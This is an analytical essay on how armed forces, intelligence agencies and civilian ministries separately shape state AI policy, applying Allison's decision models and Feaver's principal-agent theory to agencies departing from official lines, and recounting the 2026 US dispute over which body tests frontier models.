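# Militaries, intelligence services and civilian ministries as separate actors in state AI policy

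## The institutions that make AI policy inside a state

Several institutions with different jobs make a state's policy on artificial intelligence. Armed forces buy AI for war. Intelligence services use it to sift the information they collect and to attack or defend computer networks. Civilian ministries regulate the companies that build it, promote its use in the economy and negotiate about it with other governments. Each has its own budget, legal powers and chief. People outside a country still tend to speak of what "Washington" or "Beijing" wants, as though one person made the decisions.

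Outsiders mostly hear the official line, which is what a head of government or foreign ministry publicly states as national policy. In Lima in November 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. As of mid-2026 that was the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the talks that Washington and Beijing were then preparing. An official line differs from an order, since officials may never turn a president's declared policy into instructions, and ministers can issue instructions without publishing them.

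Governments had trouble dividing responsibility for new weapons long before AI. In March 1948, as the Air Force and the Navy quarrelled over strategic nuclear bombers, James Forrestal, the first US secretary of defense, asked the chiefs of the armed services, "Who will do what with what?" The chiefs' meeting at Key West, Florida, produced an agreement on the main functions of each service, but the rivalries soon flared up again over atomic weapons, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Disputes over AI extend well beyond the armed services, because the same product interests soldiers, spies, trade officials and regulators.

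### Models, tests and weapons

That product is usually a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An example from 2026 is Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic. A single model can write software, find flaws in other people's software, summarise intercepted messages and answer questions about biology, so its uses fall under many agencies, and no single agency is responsible for all of them. Private companies build these models, so governments' role is to buy, test or regulate them.

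Model evaluation is structured testing of what an AI model can do, including dangerous things. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models to judge whether they could help someone acquire nuclear or radiological weapons. The testing takes place in a Top Secret setting because testers must know the correct answers about bomb design to tell whether the model's answers are correct. An agency therefore needs access to the model as well as the secret knowledge, a combination few agencies have.

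A decision-support system is software that recommends an action, such as striking a particular target, which a person then approves or rejects. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, combines satellite and drone imagery with other data, marks objects that may be military targets and passes them to an officer, who decides whether to act on them.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. The Israeli-made Harpy drone, for example, circles over an area, searches for enemy radar signals and dives into a radar that it finds. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. If that person does nothing, the attack goes ahead, whereas a decision-support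 system leads to no attack unless a person acts.

This makes phrases such as "human control" ambiguous. In its 2023 summary of the rules, the Department of Defense required that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser demand than approval of every strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, traces a gap in US policy to the lack of any shared meaning for "autonomous weapons". Without one, two officials can give the same assurance in good faith and have different machines in mind.

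### Armed forces

Commanders want AI that lets them find, decide and strike faster than an enemy, and they want it soon. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), signed on 5 June, President Donald Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". He gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so that military users would no longer work with weaker models than the public has. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

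Militaries fear falling behind a rival. They also fear depending on a supplier, because the company that builds a model could in principle switch it off, weaken it or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Trump's memorandum requires the agencies to prevent this through contract clauses or other means, and blames earlier administrations for leaving the forces reliant on single vendors. A more ordinary worry is that a system will fail, so the memorandum also requires testing for reliability and for the ability to monitor and correct a system.

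The armed forces' most obvious power is their spending. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet on the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Trump also instructed the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. A harsher measure under US law is the supply-chain risk designation, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars the supplier from defence work.

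Armed forces also write many of the rules that bind them. The US rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which one deputy defense secretary issued in 2012 and another reissued in 2023. (The department has also used the title Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.) The president's June memorandum required the secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, but the department still drafts the text. Officers have their own channels to foreign militaries but rarely use them to state national policy. Other governments learn more from what a military buys, deploys and uses in exercises.

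### Intelligence services

Intelligence services collect far more than their analysts can read, and AI helps them read it. The services also want to know what rivals are doing with the technology. Trump's memorandum instructs the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies, their uses and the policies that govern them, where these threaten the United States.

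Intelligence agencies worry that foreign services could steal a model or copy it by distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. Models that find software flaws pose a more awkward problem for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, which both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones. If a company releases such a model to everyone, the NSA's targets can use it to repair the weaknesses the agency exploits, and its enemies can use it to find new ones. Analysts at the Asia Society expect the NSA to insist on a large role in assessing frontier models and deciding when companies may release them.

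Secrecy is the power that most distinguishes intelligence services. The United States publishes a single figure for its main intelligence programme, a request of $81.9 billion for the 2027 fiscal year. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* leaves nearly all the detail to a classified annex. A foreign government cannot tell from the published information how much of the money goes to AI or which AI projects it funds.

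Separate legal authority matters as much. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the 2023 text of directive 3000.09, applies only to organisations within that department. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which has been actively involved in using armed drones. A foreign reader would therefore be wrong to take the directive as the policy of the whole United States.

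Intelligence services also talk to their foreign counterparts, but in private, and leaders can disown what is said. The services seldom speak for the state in public.

### Civilian ministries and regulators

Civilian offices vary widely in their aims. Economic ministries want growth, exports and a competitive domestic industry, and they fear that heavy rules will slow that industry or drive it away. Regulators want to know what companies are doing before something goes wrong, and they fear being blamed afterwards. The first concern of China's main AI regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was political, to keep AI systems from undermining the state's controls on online content. Sheehan finds in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that over roughly the past two years the agency has widened its attention to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI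 agents.

Civilian ministries and regulators hold legal powers over companies that militaries and intelligence services usually lack. The Chinese regulator runs the registration system that generative AI services must clear, and it requires security assessments from developers of large models. In the United States, the Commerce Department controls exports, and in 2026 it used that authority to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce office with the most experience of testing frontier models, cannot stop a release, and companies submit their models to it voluntarily. Officials who understand the models often have no authority to make decisions about them, while the officials with that authority often cannot test them. The Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap", and China has a version of it.

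Foreign ministries speak for the state abroad, so they voice much of its official position on AI, but in many governments they have little other power over AI policy. The Asia Society judges that China's foreign ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the regulators, the police or the army on AI. Sheehan notes that, in the Chinese system generally, the people best placed to deal with Americans often have little real power, while those with power often have little experience of dealing with foreigners or little wish to do so. He cautions that outsiders have limited insight into such internal politics and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

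### The main bodies in four countries

The three kinds of institution overlap. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and the main Russian and Israeli military intelligence organisations are part of their countries' armed forces.

| Country | Body | Kind | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Department of Defense (Department of War) | Armed forces | Buys and uses military AI; writes rules for its weapons |
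| | National Security Agency | Intelligence | Electronic spying; cyber attack and defence |
| | Central Intelligence Agency | Intelligence | Foreign spying and covert action |
| | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies |
| | Department of Commerce, including CAISI | Civilian | Tests models; sets standards; controls exports |
| | Department of Energy | Civilian | Runs nuclear laboratories; tests models for nuclear risk |
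| | Treasury | Civilian | Economic talks with China, including on AI |
| | State Department | Civilian | Diplomacy and arms control |
| China | People's Liberation Army | Armed forces | Develops and uses military AI |
| | Ministry of State Security | Intelligence | Foreign intelligence; tests for cyber weaknesses |
| | Ministry of Public Security | Civilian (police) | Policing; network security |
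| | Cyberspace Administration | Civilian | Regulates and registers AI services |
| | National Development and Reform Commission | Civilian | Economic planning; coordinates AI policy |
| | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Civilian | Industrial uses and technical standards |
| | Ministry of Science and Technology | Civilian | Research strategy and funding |
| | Ministry of Commerce | Civilian | Export controls |
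| | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Civilian | Speaks for China on AI abroad |
| Russia | Ministry of Defence | Armed forces | Buys and uses military AI |
| | GRU | Intelligence (military) | Military spying and cyber operations |
| | Federal Security Service (FSB) | Intelligence | Internal security; counter-intelligence |
| | Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) | Intelligence | Spying abroad |
| | Ministry of Economic Development | Civilian | AI in the civilian economy |
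| | Ministry of Digital Development | Civilian | Digital services and regulation |
| | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Civilian | Speaks for Russia in weapons talks |
| Israel | Israel Defense Forces | Armed forces | Use AI in operations, including targeting |
| | Ministry of Defense | Armed forces | Buys weapons; funds research; licenses arms exports |
| | Military Intelligence Directorate | Intelligence (military) | Collects and analyses intelligence for the forces |
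| | Mossad | Intelligence | Spying abroad |
| | Shin Bet | Intelligence | Internal security |
| | Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology | Civilian | Civilian AI policy |
| | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Civilian | Speaks for Israel in weapons talks |

### Coordination at the centre

Governments try to coordinate these bodies through an interagency process, the meetings, committees and clearances agencies use to agree on a common policy. In the United States, the White House runs this process. For about eight months of 2026, the work on AI went through Susie Wiles, who was Trump's chief of staff at the time. *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, in The Information, describes the gap that staff upheavals left afterward.

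On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names its heads as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries are members. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) also lists Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, as a co-chair. Kupor told Curi that "there is no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. But Curi also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles encouraged some oversight of AI companies, while the Pentagon's Emil Michael was wary of it.

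*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted a charter at its first official meeting and commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cyber risks, biological risks and control of AI models. The task force has 120 days to finish its work. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) highlights that the civilian agency that defends American infrastructure against hackers has no visible part in it.

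In China, Communist Party commissions stand above the ministries. Sheehan reports that after the release of ChatGPT, party leaders gave the National Development and Reform Commission the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries but never announced it. He cannot say how well the coordination works. The army answers to a separate Central Military Commission. Xi heads both the party and that commission.

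In Russia, too, the president links the military, the intelligence services and the civilian ministries. He chairs the Security Council, whose members include the defence minister, the security chiefs and the foreign minister, while the prime minister's government runs the civilian programmes. In Israel, the cabinet and the Prime Minister's Office provide the link, and the Office houses a National Security Council and a directorate for AI.

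### When conduct departs from the official line

Suppose a foreign minister declares that a person approves every air strike, and observers then find one of that country's drone units attacking without a person's approval. The explanation could be tacit approval, if the head of government knew and accepted it; drift, if leaders did not notice or never gave the unit any instruction; or defiance, if the unit's commander ignored a clear order.

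When an agency's conduct departs from the official line, what another government should conclude depends on how that happened. The agency may have had tacit approval, drifted from policy, or defied its leaders. Film of an attack would look the same in all three cases, but the right response would differ. If the government tacitly approved the attack, the minister's next assurance on the subject deserves little trust. If the unit drifted from policy, a private complaint might be enough to bring it back into line. Defiance is the most worrying case for anyone negotiating with that government, because its leaders may make a promise sincerely and still be unable to keep it.

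## Why agencies under one government pursue different aims

An outsider trying to tell tacit approval from drift or defiance needs some idea of why an agency would depart from the official line. Much of the scholarship on that question grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, used the crisis to compare ways of explaining what governments do.

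Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that most analysts explain foreign policy as though a government were a single person choosing means to an end, usually without realizing it. One of his examples came from the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union was deploying a system to shoot down ballistic missiles while it seemed to be seeking better relations with Washington. President Lyndon Johnson called this a paradox. For Allison, it is puzzling only if one consistent actor chose both policies. Outsiders face much the same problem when a government calls for limits on military AI and buys autonomous drones in the same month.

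### One decision explained three ways

In an invented case, a country's foreign ministry tells the United Nations that its army will not use a new AI tool that supports artillery officers' targeting decisions until testing ends in December. In June, foreign intelligence learns that two brigades are already using it.

In Allison's Model I, the rational policy model, this is a choice by a unified government. The cabinet expected a neighbour to field a similar tool by autumn, weighed that danger against the embarrassment of breaking its word, and went ahead. An analyst using this model looks for the goal that makes early fielding sensible, then treats the fielding as evidence of that goal, so the UN assurance starts to look like a deception. The analyst would also expect the cabinet to reverse its decision if the diplomatic damage became serious enough.

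Model II, the organisational process model, explains the same event as the output of large organisations following their usual procedures. The army distributes the tool as an update to the brigades' existing mapping software, so the software office treats it like any other update. The office's checklist covers viruses and compatibility but not targeting. The foreign ministry's pledge stays in a diplomatic file because nobody turned it into an order. In this account, no one decided to break the pledge, and adding a question about targeting to the checklist might have prevented the breach.

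Similarly, in 1962 the Air Force had no plan for striking only the missile sites in Cuba. It had a plan for bombing the island as part of an invasion, so it talked of some 500 sorties when there were only about 40 known sites. It had also classified the missiles as mobile, so its commander would not guarantee that a limited strike would destroy them all. Civilian experts worked out the following week that the missiles were not mobile, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade.

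In Model III, the bureaucratic politics model, the event results from bargaining among officials. The artillery chief wants the tool in every brigade before the next budget, but the head of testing wants no brigade to have it before December. The intelligence chief supplies the data and wants to keep control of it. The foreign minister, who would object to any early use, misses the last meeting. The defence minister gives the tool to two brigades, calls it a trial and leaves the data with the intelligence service, an outcome nobody had proposed. A foreign government that counts two brigades rather than ten may read the number as a careful signal of restraint. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, Halperin warns that what looks like an orchestrated attempt to influence another country may be a shaky compromise between rivals at home.

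Officials' bargaining aims depend a good deal on where they work. Allison and Halperin wrote in 1972 that senior bureaucrats look after the health of their organisation, which "depends on maintaining influence, fulfilling its missions, and securing the necessary capabilities" (quoted by Clayton in *Allison's Slow "Waltz" with Structure in Foreign Policy Analysis*). A Penn State teaching summary of Allison's propositions more bluntly describes organisational health as growth in budget, manpower and territory. A new AI tool offers an agency all of these at once. For example, the artillery chief who fields it first has a claim on next year's funding and on the mission.

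Foreign governments usually see only the result. Allison compared them to someone who watches a chess game on a screen and naturally assumes that one player is making all the moves. After several games, the watcher might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations is moving the pieces, each following its own routine, or that several players with different aims are arguing over every move.

### Delegation

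Allison's models describe how a government arrives at an action. They are less helpful for explaining when an agency will depart from a clear instruction. For that, political scientists borrowed from economics the idea of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out and knows more about it. The usual example is a car owner and a mechanic. The owner cannot tell which repairs the car needs, and the mechanic earns more by recommending expensive ones.

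In *Armed servants*, Feaver (2003) applied the idea to civilian leaders and soldiers, arguing that military obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. Feaver calls obedience "working" and its opposite "shirking", so even an army that labours day and night is shirking if its civilian leaders did not choose the goal. *Agency Theory*, an article that assesses Feaver's model for African states, explains that he thinks civilians want the military to do what they asked, competently and with full effort, and also want to remain the ones who decide which decisions to leave to the military. Feaver writes, "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong." A general who adopts a targeting tool without asking fails them on the second point, even if the tool works perfectly.

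Feaver assumes that officers want honour, autonomy, and policies that give them overwhelming superiority in battle and do not waste their lives. On these assumptions, officers would favour an AI tool that promises fewer casualties but would not welcome outside testers, who reduce their autonomy.

Leaders can keep watch by limiting what they delegate, choosing officers whose views they trust, or promising lighter supervision in return for good behaviour. They can also rely on what Feaver calls fire alarms, third parties such as journalists, think tanks or a rival service with their own reasons to object. More intrusively, they can use "police patrols", which are audits and compulsory reports, or take back the authority they gave. In its account of the theory, the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that leaders are likely to choose less intrusive monitoring when monitoring is more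 burdensome.

Earlier work on principals and agents mostly assumed that leaders would punish disobedience when they discovered it. Feaver's main addition is that they may instead tolerate it in soldiers, who have weapons, public prestige and the moral standing of people who risk their lives. Penalties range from budget cuts and closer supervision to forced retirement and courts-martial, but they deter officers only if the officers believe they will be used.

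### When an agency departs from its instructions

This reasoning fits into one line. An agency departs from an instruction when

b > q × s

where b is the private benefit of departing compared with complying, q is the chance that leaders detect the departure, and s is the penalty the agency expects if they do. All the amounts are on one scale, whose units are arbitrary. Feaver's point about punishment belongs inside s. If the rules prescribe a penalty of 20 but leaders impose it only half the time, s is 10.

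Suppose an agency gains b = 3 by departing from its leaders' policy and faces a penalty of s = 10 if they find out. If the chance q that they find out is 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than 3, so the agency departs. If q is 0.4, the expected penalty is 4, so the agency complies. The threshold is q = b/s = 0.3.

Secrecy lowers q, the chance of detection. Few people can see a classified programme, and most of what Feaver calls fire alarms, such as journalists and outside analysts, cannot report on it because they do not know it exists. If classification cuts q from 0.4 to 0.2, an agency that used to comply will stop complying, even though nobody's aims have changed.

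In war, a brigade commander under fire who believes the targeting tool will save soldiers has much more to gain from using it in June. If that gain, b, rises from 3 to 5 while the chance of a penalty, q, stays at 0.4 and its size, s, stays at 10, the expected penalty of 4 no longer deters the commander.

A leader's favour lowers s. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, asked when civilians punish shirking, and compared two cases in which they saw little doubt of insubordination. General Douglas MacArthur defied President Harry Truman during the Korean War, and Truman dismissed him. General Colin Powell blocked President Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the armed forces, and kept his post until his term ended. An agency whose chief expects Powell's treatment might put s at 6. With q at 0.4, the expected penalty then falls to 2.4,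 below a benefit of 3.

The effects compound, so with b at 5 and s at 6, leaders would need a chance of detection above 0.83 to secure compliance. They are very unlikely to have that in a secret wartime programme.

The condition assumes that agencies weigh gains and losses evenly and that disobedience is not a loss in itself. Officers with a strong sense of honour would see it as one. If breaking an order carries an internal loss of 2, an agency facing q = 0.2 compares a gain of 3 with a total loss of 4 and complies. But officers' principles do not always help leaders. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Four Guardians* discusses a book that tries to refine Feaver's theory by looking at the cultures of the military services. It points out that officers who faithfully follow their service's principles can still produce bad policy if those principles do not suit the problem.

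### What AI software changes

Software tends to raise the benefit, b, because it is cheap. A new missile needs years of work and a budget vote, so leaders have many chances to reject it. A unit can copy a targeting tool at almost no cost and see results within days, so a fairly junior commander can gain the benefit without asking anyone for money.

It also makes it harder to keep q high. A brigade with the tool looks the same from the air as one without it. Engineers can change how confident the software must be before it recommends a target, then change it back before an inspection. Spotting this takes people who can read the code and test the model, and leaders' offices rarely employ many of them. But software can also record every recommendation and approval, which is more than anyone can usually reconstruct about a soldier's decisions in the field. Compared with older weapons, q could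 be higher if leaders hold those records and have their own staff to read them, but it will probably be lower if the agency holds them. The supplier's engineers may also notice what the agency is doing, which makes the company another possible fire alarm.

Leaders may find it hard to punish an agency for how it uses an AI tool. Blame spreads easily among the officer who approved a strike, the contractor who tuned the software and the office that called it a routine update. The agency can also quickly switch the tool off and declare the matter closed, and leaders may hesitate to punish the only people who know how to run the system. Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that states face this dilemma with private AI companies, since the most competent companies are the hardest to control and tighter control erodes their competence. The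 same logic seems to apply to an agency with rare skills. Tallo, in a University of Chicago dissertation, describes leaders making a similar choice about their own officials, depending on trust. Those who put control first exclude or politicise the bureaucracy, while those who put competence first leave it more independent.

A leader cannot easily decide how often to check on an agency, because the agency adapts. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) describes a similar game in which the United States chooses between intensive and casual inspection of Cuba while the Soviet Union chooses whether to install missiles. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so each side has to be unpredictable.

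The same structure fits a leader and an agency. Suppose b is still 3 and s is still 10, and an audit always detects a departure, costs the leader 1 and saves the leader 5 if the agency has departed. If the leader always audits, the agency complies, so the audits find nothing and the leader stops auditing. The agency then departs, and the leader starts auditing again. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which the leader audits 30 per cent of the time and the agency departs 20 per cent of the time. At those rates, the agency is indifferent between complying and departing (0.3 × 10 = 3), and the leader is indifferent between auditing and not auditing (0.2 × 5 = 1).

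Doubling the penalty to 20 lets the leader audit half as often, but the agency still departs 20 per cent of the time. Halving the cost of an audit cuts departures to 10 per cent. For AI tools, this favours spending on readable records and on people who can interpret them before writing harsher rules. The result depends on both sides choosing at once. Bendor and Hammond note that the mixture disappears when one side moves first, so a leader who could credibly commit in advance to auditing, say, 35 per cent of the time would get full compliance.

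### Three tests

The departure condition describes defiance most directly, because it assumes that leaders gave an instruction. When leaders tacitly approve of a departure, the penalty s is zero, so even certain detection does not deter an agency. The condition does not cover drift, including cases where leaders issued an order that never reached the people doing the work.

An outsider can ask whether there was an instruction, whether leaders knew, and what they did once it came out.

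| | Instruction the agency knew about | Leaders' knowledge beforehand | Leaders' response afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit approval | Perhaps | They knew and let it continue | Nothing, a token rebuke or a reward |
| Drift | No | They had not noticed | A new order, after which the conduct stops |
| Defiance | Yes | They did not know, or knew and objected | Punishment, or a visible struggle to impose it |

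In the invented case, the foreign ministry's statement to the United Nations is the official line and does not count as an instruction. If the chief of staff had also sent every brigade an order in January forbidding use before December, that would count. A briefing to the defence minister in April that listed the two brigades would show that the minister knew. The president might still have heard nothing, so it matters which leader the evidence concerns. The government might withdraw the tool in July and discipline the officers, or it might promote them.

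Foreign governments rarely see the order or briefing behind an action, so they judge whether it was authorised by how leaders respond. That response can be misleading. Leaders may leave a general's defiance unpunished because the general is popular or the war is going badly, which makes the defiance look approved. They may also stage a reprimand for conduct they had quietly authorised.

Leaders have their own reasons for blurring the difference between what they ordered and what agencies did on their own. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, observed that they may find it useful to have others think of them as "ineffectual rather than evil". A president who authorised the early use of a targeting tool, for example, would much rather have others attribute it to agency drift.

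### Do agencies matter as much as this suggests?

That remark is part of a wider attack on Allison. Krasner thought the bureaucratic account obscured the president's power and gave high officials an excuse. The president appoints the heads of the agencies and can dismiss them. He also chooses whom to listen to, and in the crisis Kennedy relied heavily on his brother Robert, whose post gave him no claim to a say in it. The president can reward or starve any bureau through the budget. Officials also do not always argue for their own institution's interests. In 1962 the military pressed for force, while Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, at first proposed a diplomatic response. Krasner wrote that when agencies do go their own way, it is because the president is not paying attention.

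Krasner conceded that Allison was more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they reach them. Kennedy was giving the crisis nearly all his time, and he personally ordered the Navy to pull the blockade in from 800 miles to 500 to give the Soviet leader more time. The Navy did not do so promptly. It was also forcing Soviet submarines to surface while the president and his advisers did not know it had made contact with Soviet ships.

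Much AI policy consists of this kind of detail, such as software settings, updates and rules about who must approve what. Krasner's argument is therefore strongest on the few AI questions that a head of government follows personally and weakest on the rest. It also explains drift rather well, since a leader's attention helps determine q. Bendor and Hammond cite a 1975 test by Kohl, who found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it. Leaders may pay even less attention to the machinery of control. Feaver and Kohn (2021), in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, write that senior American officers support civilian control but have thought little about how it works, and that civilian leaders seem to think about it even less.

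Bendor and Hammond criticized the models themselves. They sorted theories of policymaking by the number of decision-makers, whether those people share goals, how rational they are and how much they know. Under this scheme, Models II and III, which Allison meant to be distinct, could fall into the same category. They found Model I too simple because it left out uncertainty and hardly considered how an opponent might respond. They thought Model III included so many factors, down to officials' personalities, that it ruled almost nothing out. "In general, a model that includes everything explains nothing," they wrote. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, judged that the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book still had not resolved some of the conceptual problems.

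They also rejected the idea that an organisation with simple routines must behave predictably. For example, repeatedly replacing x with 3.7x(1 − x), starting from 0.4, gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, which looks random although the rule involves no chance. Similarly, a foreign analyst who knows an army's procedure for software updates may still be unable to predict what the army will field next.

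These criticisms seem right. Analysts can use the three models to find explanations they might otherwise miss, but the models are a poor basis for prediction. The departure condition is narrower and easier to prove wrong, because it implies that compliance should rise when leaders get better at detecting departures. But nobody can measure b, q or s for a real agency, so the condition supports claims about direction, such as that secrecy makes departure more likely, and the worked numbers only illustrate those claims.

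The scope of Feaver's theory is also uncertain. He confined it to countries where soldiers accept that civilians may punish them. *Agency Theory* disputes this limit, arguing that weak governments can rely on regional bodies such as the African Union to monitor and punish their militaries. The African Union acted against Mauritania after the 2005 coup there, though the article concedes that this did not reverse the coup. Feaver's condition should still hold where a ruling party or a president can dismiss generals at will, though the penalties look very different.

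A last objection is that a government may split the roles deliberately, having its diplomats reassure foreigners while its army builds. Bendor and Hammond's scheme allows for this, since it includes governments whose many decision-makers all share the same goals. In the terms used here, a planned division of roles is the most complete form of tacit approval. Shared goals do not guarantee coordination, however. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, which no one in Washington wanted, and Kennedy reportedly remarked that somebody always fails to get the word.

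A planned split is difficult to tell from a real quarrel because officials can fake most of the signs. Ministers can complain in public, and their aides can leak stories of furious meetings, without anyone giving up anything. The loss of something the government values is harder to fake. A government that was only pretending to be divided would normally avoid dismissing a capable commander or switching off a useful targeting tool in the middle of a war.

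## The contest over who tests AI models in the United States

The American dispute of 2026 over who should test frontier models had real consequences, so it was probably not staged. One official lost his post after four days, and a presidential order went unsigned for nearly two weeks. In June an export rule cut some of Anthropic's engineers off from a model they had helped build.

The dispute arose because no part of the government was clearly responsible for the task. Several agencies usually have a fair claim to a new task, and which one gets it depends a good deal on how leaders describe the work. When a model is very good at finding flaws in software, a spy agency sees a weapon that its enemies might also get. The Commerce Department sees a product that an American company wants to sell abroad, the Treasury sees a danger to banks, and nuclear scientists want to know whether the same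 model can explain how to build a bomb. Each description supports a different agency's claim, so an agency that gets its own description into the founding document has won much of the contest before anyone discusses staff or money.

The wording of a presidential order also matters. If it lets one official decide "in consultation with" others, they can object but cannot block the decision. Agencies can also act before anyone has settled who has the authority, for instance by signing agreements with companies. Officials who are losing can leak to a newspaper, stall, or appeal directly to the president.

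### What each body brings

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI all let it evaluate their advanced models. CAISI works mostly in the open, and its mandate, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, covers unclassified evaluations of dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. (The page uses the centre's new name. This autumn Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI.)

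The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories are the only part of the government that has run ongoing classified tests of frontier models. They also worked with Anthropic on a classifier that flags dangerous questions about nuclear matters, and other developers are learning the method through an industry body.

The NSA knows which attacks foreign services can mount and which American systems are vulnerable to them. Its director also heads US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in foreign networks. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, runs a small White House office that coordinates network defence. The office has few people who could test a model, but it is close to the president, and the Asia Society's analysts describe its attempt to take the lead on frontier models as a "major power play".

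| Body | Main asset | Main weakness | Place in the order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Testers who work regularly with the leading developers | No power over releases | Unnamed; NIST's director advises |
| NSA | Secret knowledge of threats and of hacking | Remit centres on cyber and intelligence | Its director decides which models count |
| Nuclear laboratories | Experience of classified model tests | Expertise mainly nuclear and radiological | Unnamed |
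| National Cyber Director | Access to the president | Few testers | Advises on both the process and the decision |

In the spring of 2026, no agency had clear power over the release of a frontier model, so the agencies were competing partly for an authority that did not yet exist.

### From April to the June order

In April, Collin Burns became head of CAISI. The White House forced him out four days later because he had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was then in open conflict with the Pentagon and with David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI adviser. Commerce replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. The episode suggests that CAISI has little protection from the White House. It also points to a lasting difficulty in hiring, since many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to at the companies that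 build them.

Shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, the Washington Post reported that Commerce officials and national security aides disagreed over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role in evaluating AI models (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*). One source called the dispute a "knife fight". The article relies on anonymous sources describing an unpublished proposal, and some of them may have leaked to help their side, but the order that followed supports its main point.

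Trump was due to sign that order on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, after the White House had already invited AI executives. Sacks and others had persuaded him that a 90-day government review would help Chinese competitors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The Inquirer describes the review as compulsory. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the draft with the order Trump signed on 2 June, treats it as voluntary in both. BGR's reading seems safer, because Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, also found the two texts nearly identical.

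BGR's analysts found two notable changes between the draft and the signed order. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed order also sends consultation to the secretary of commerce "through" the director of NIST, whereas the draft sent it directly to the director. This second change gives Commerce a cabinet member's voice in the talks and puts a politician between the technical staff and everyone else. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought that Sacks had prevailed on delay but lost the larger dispute.

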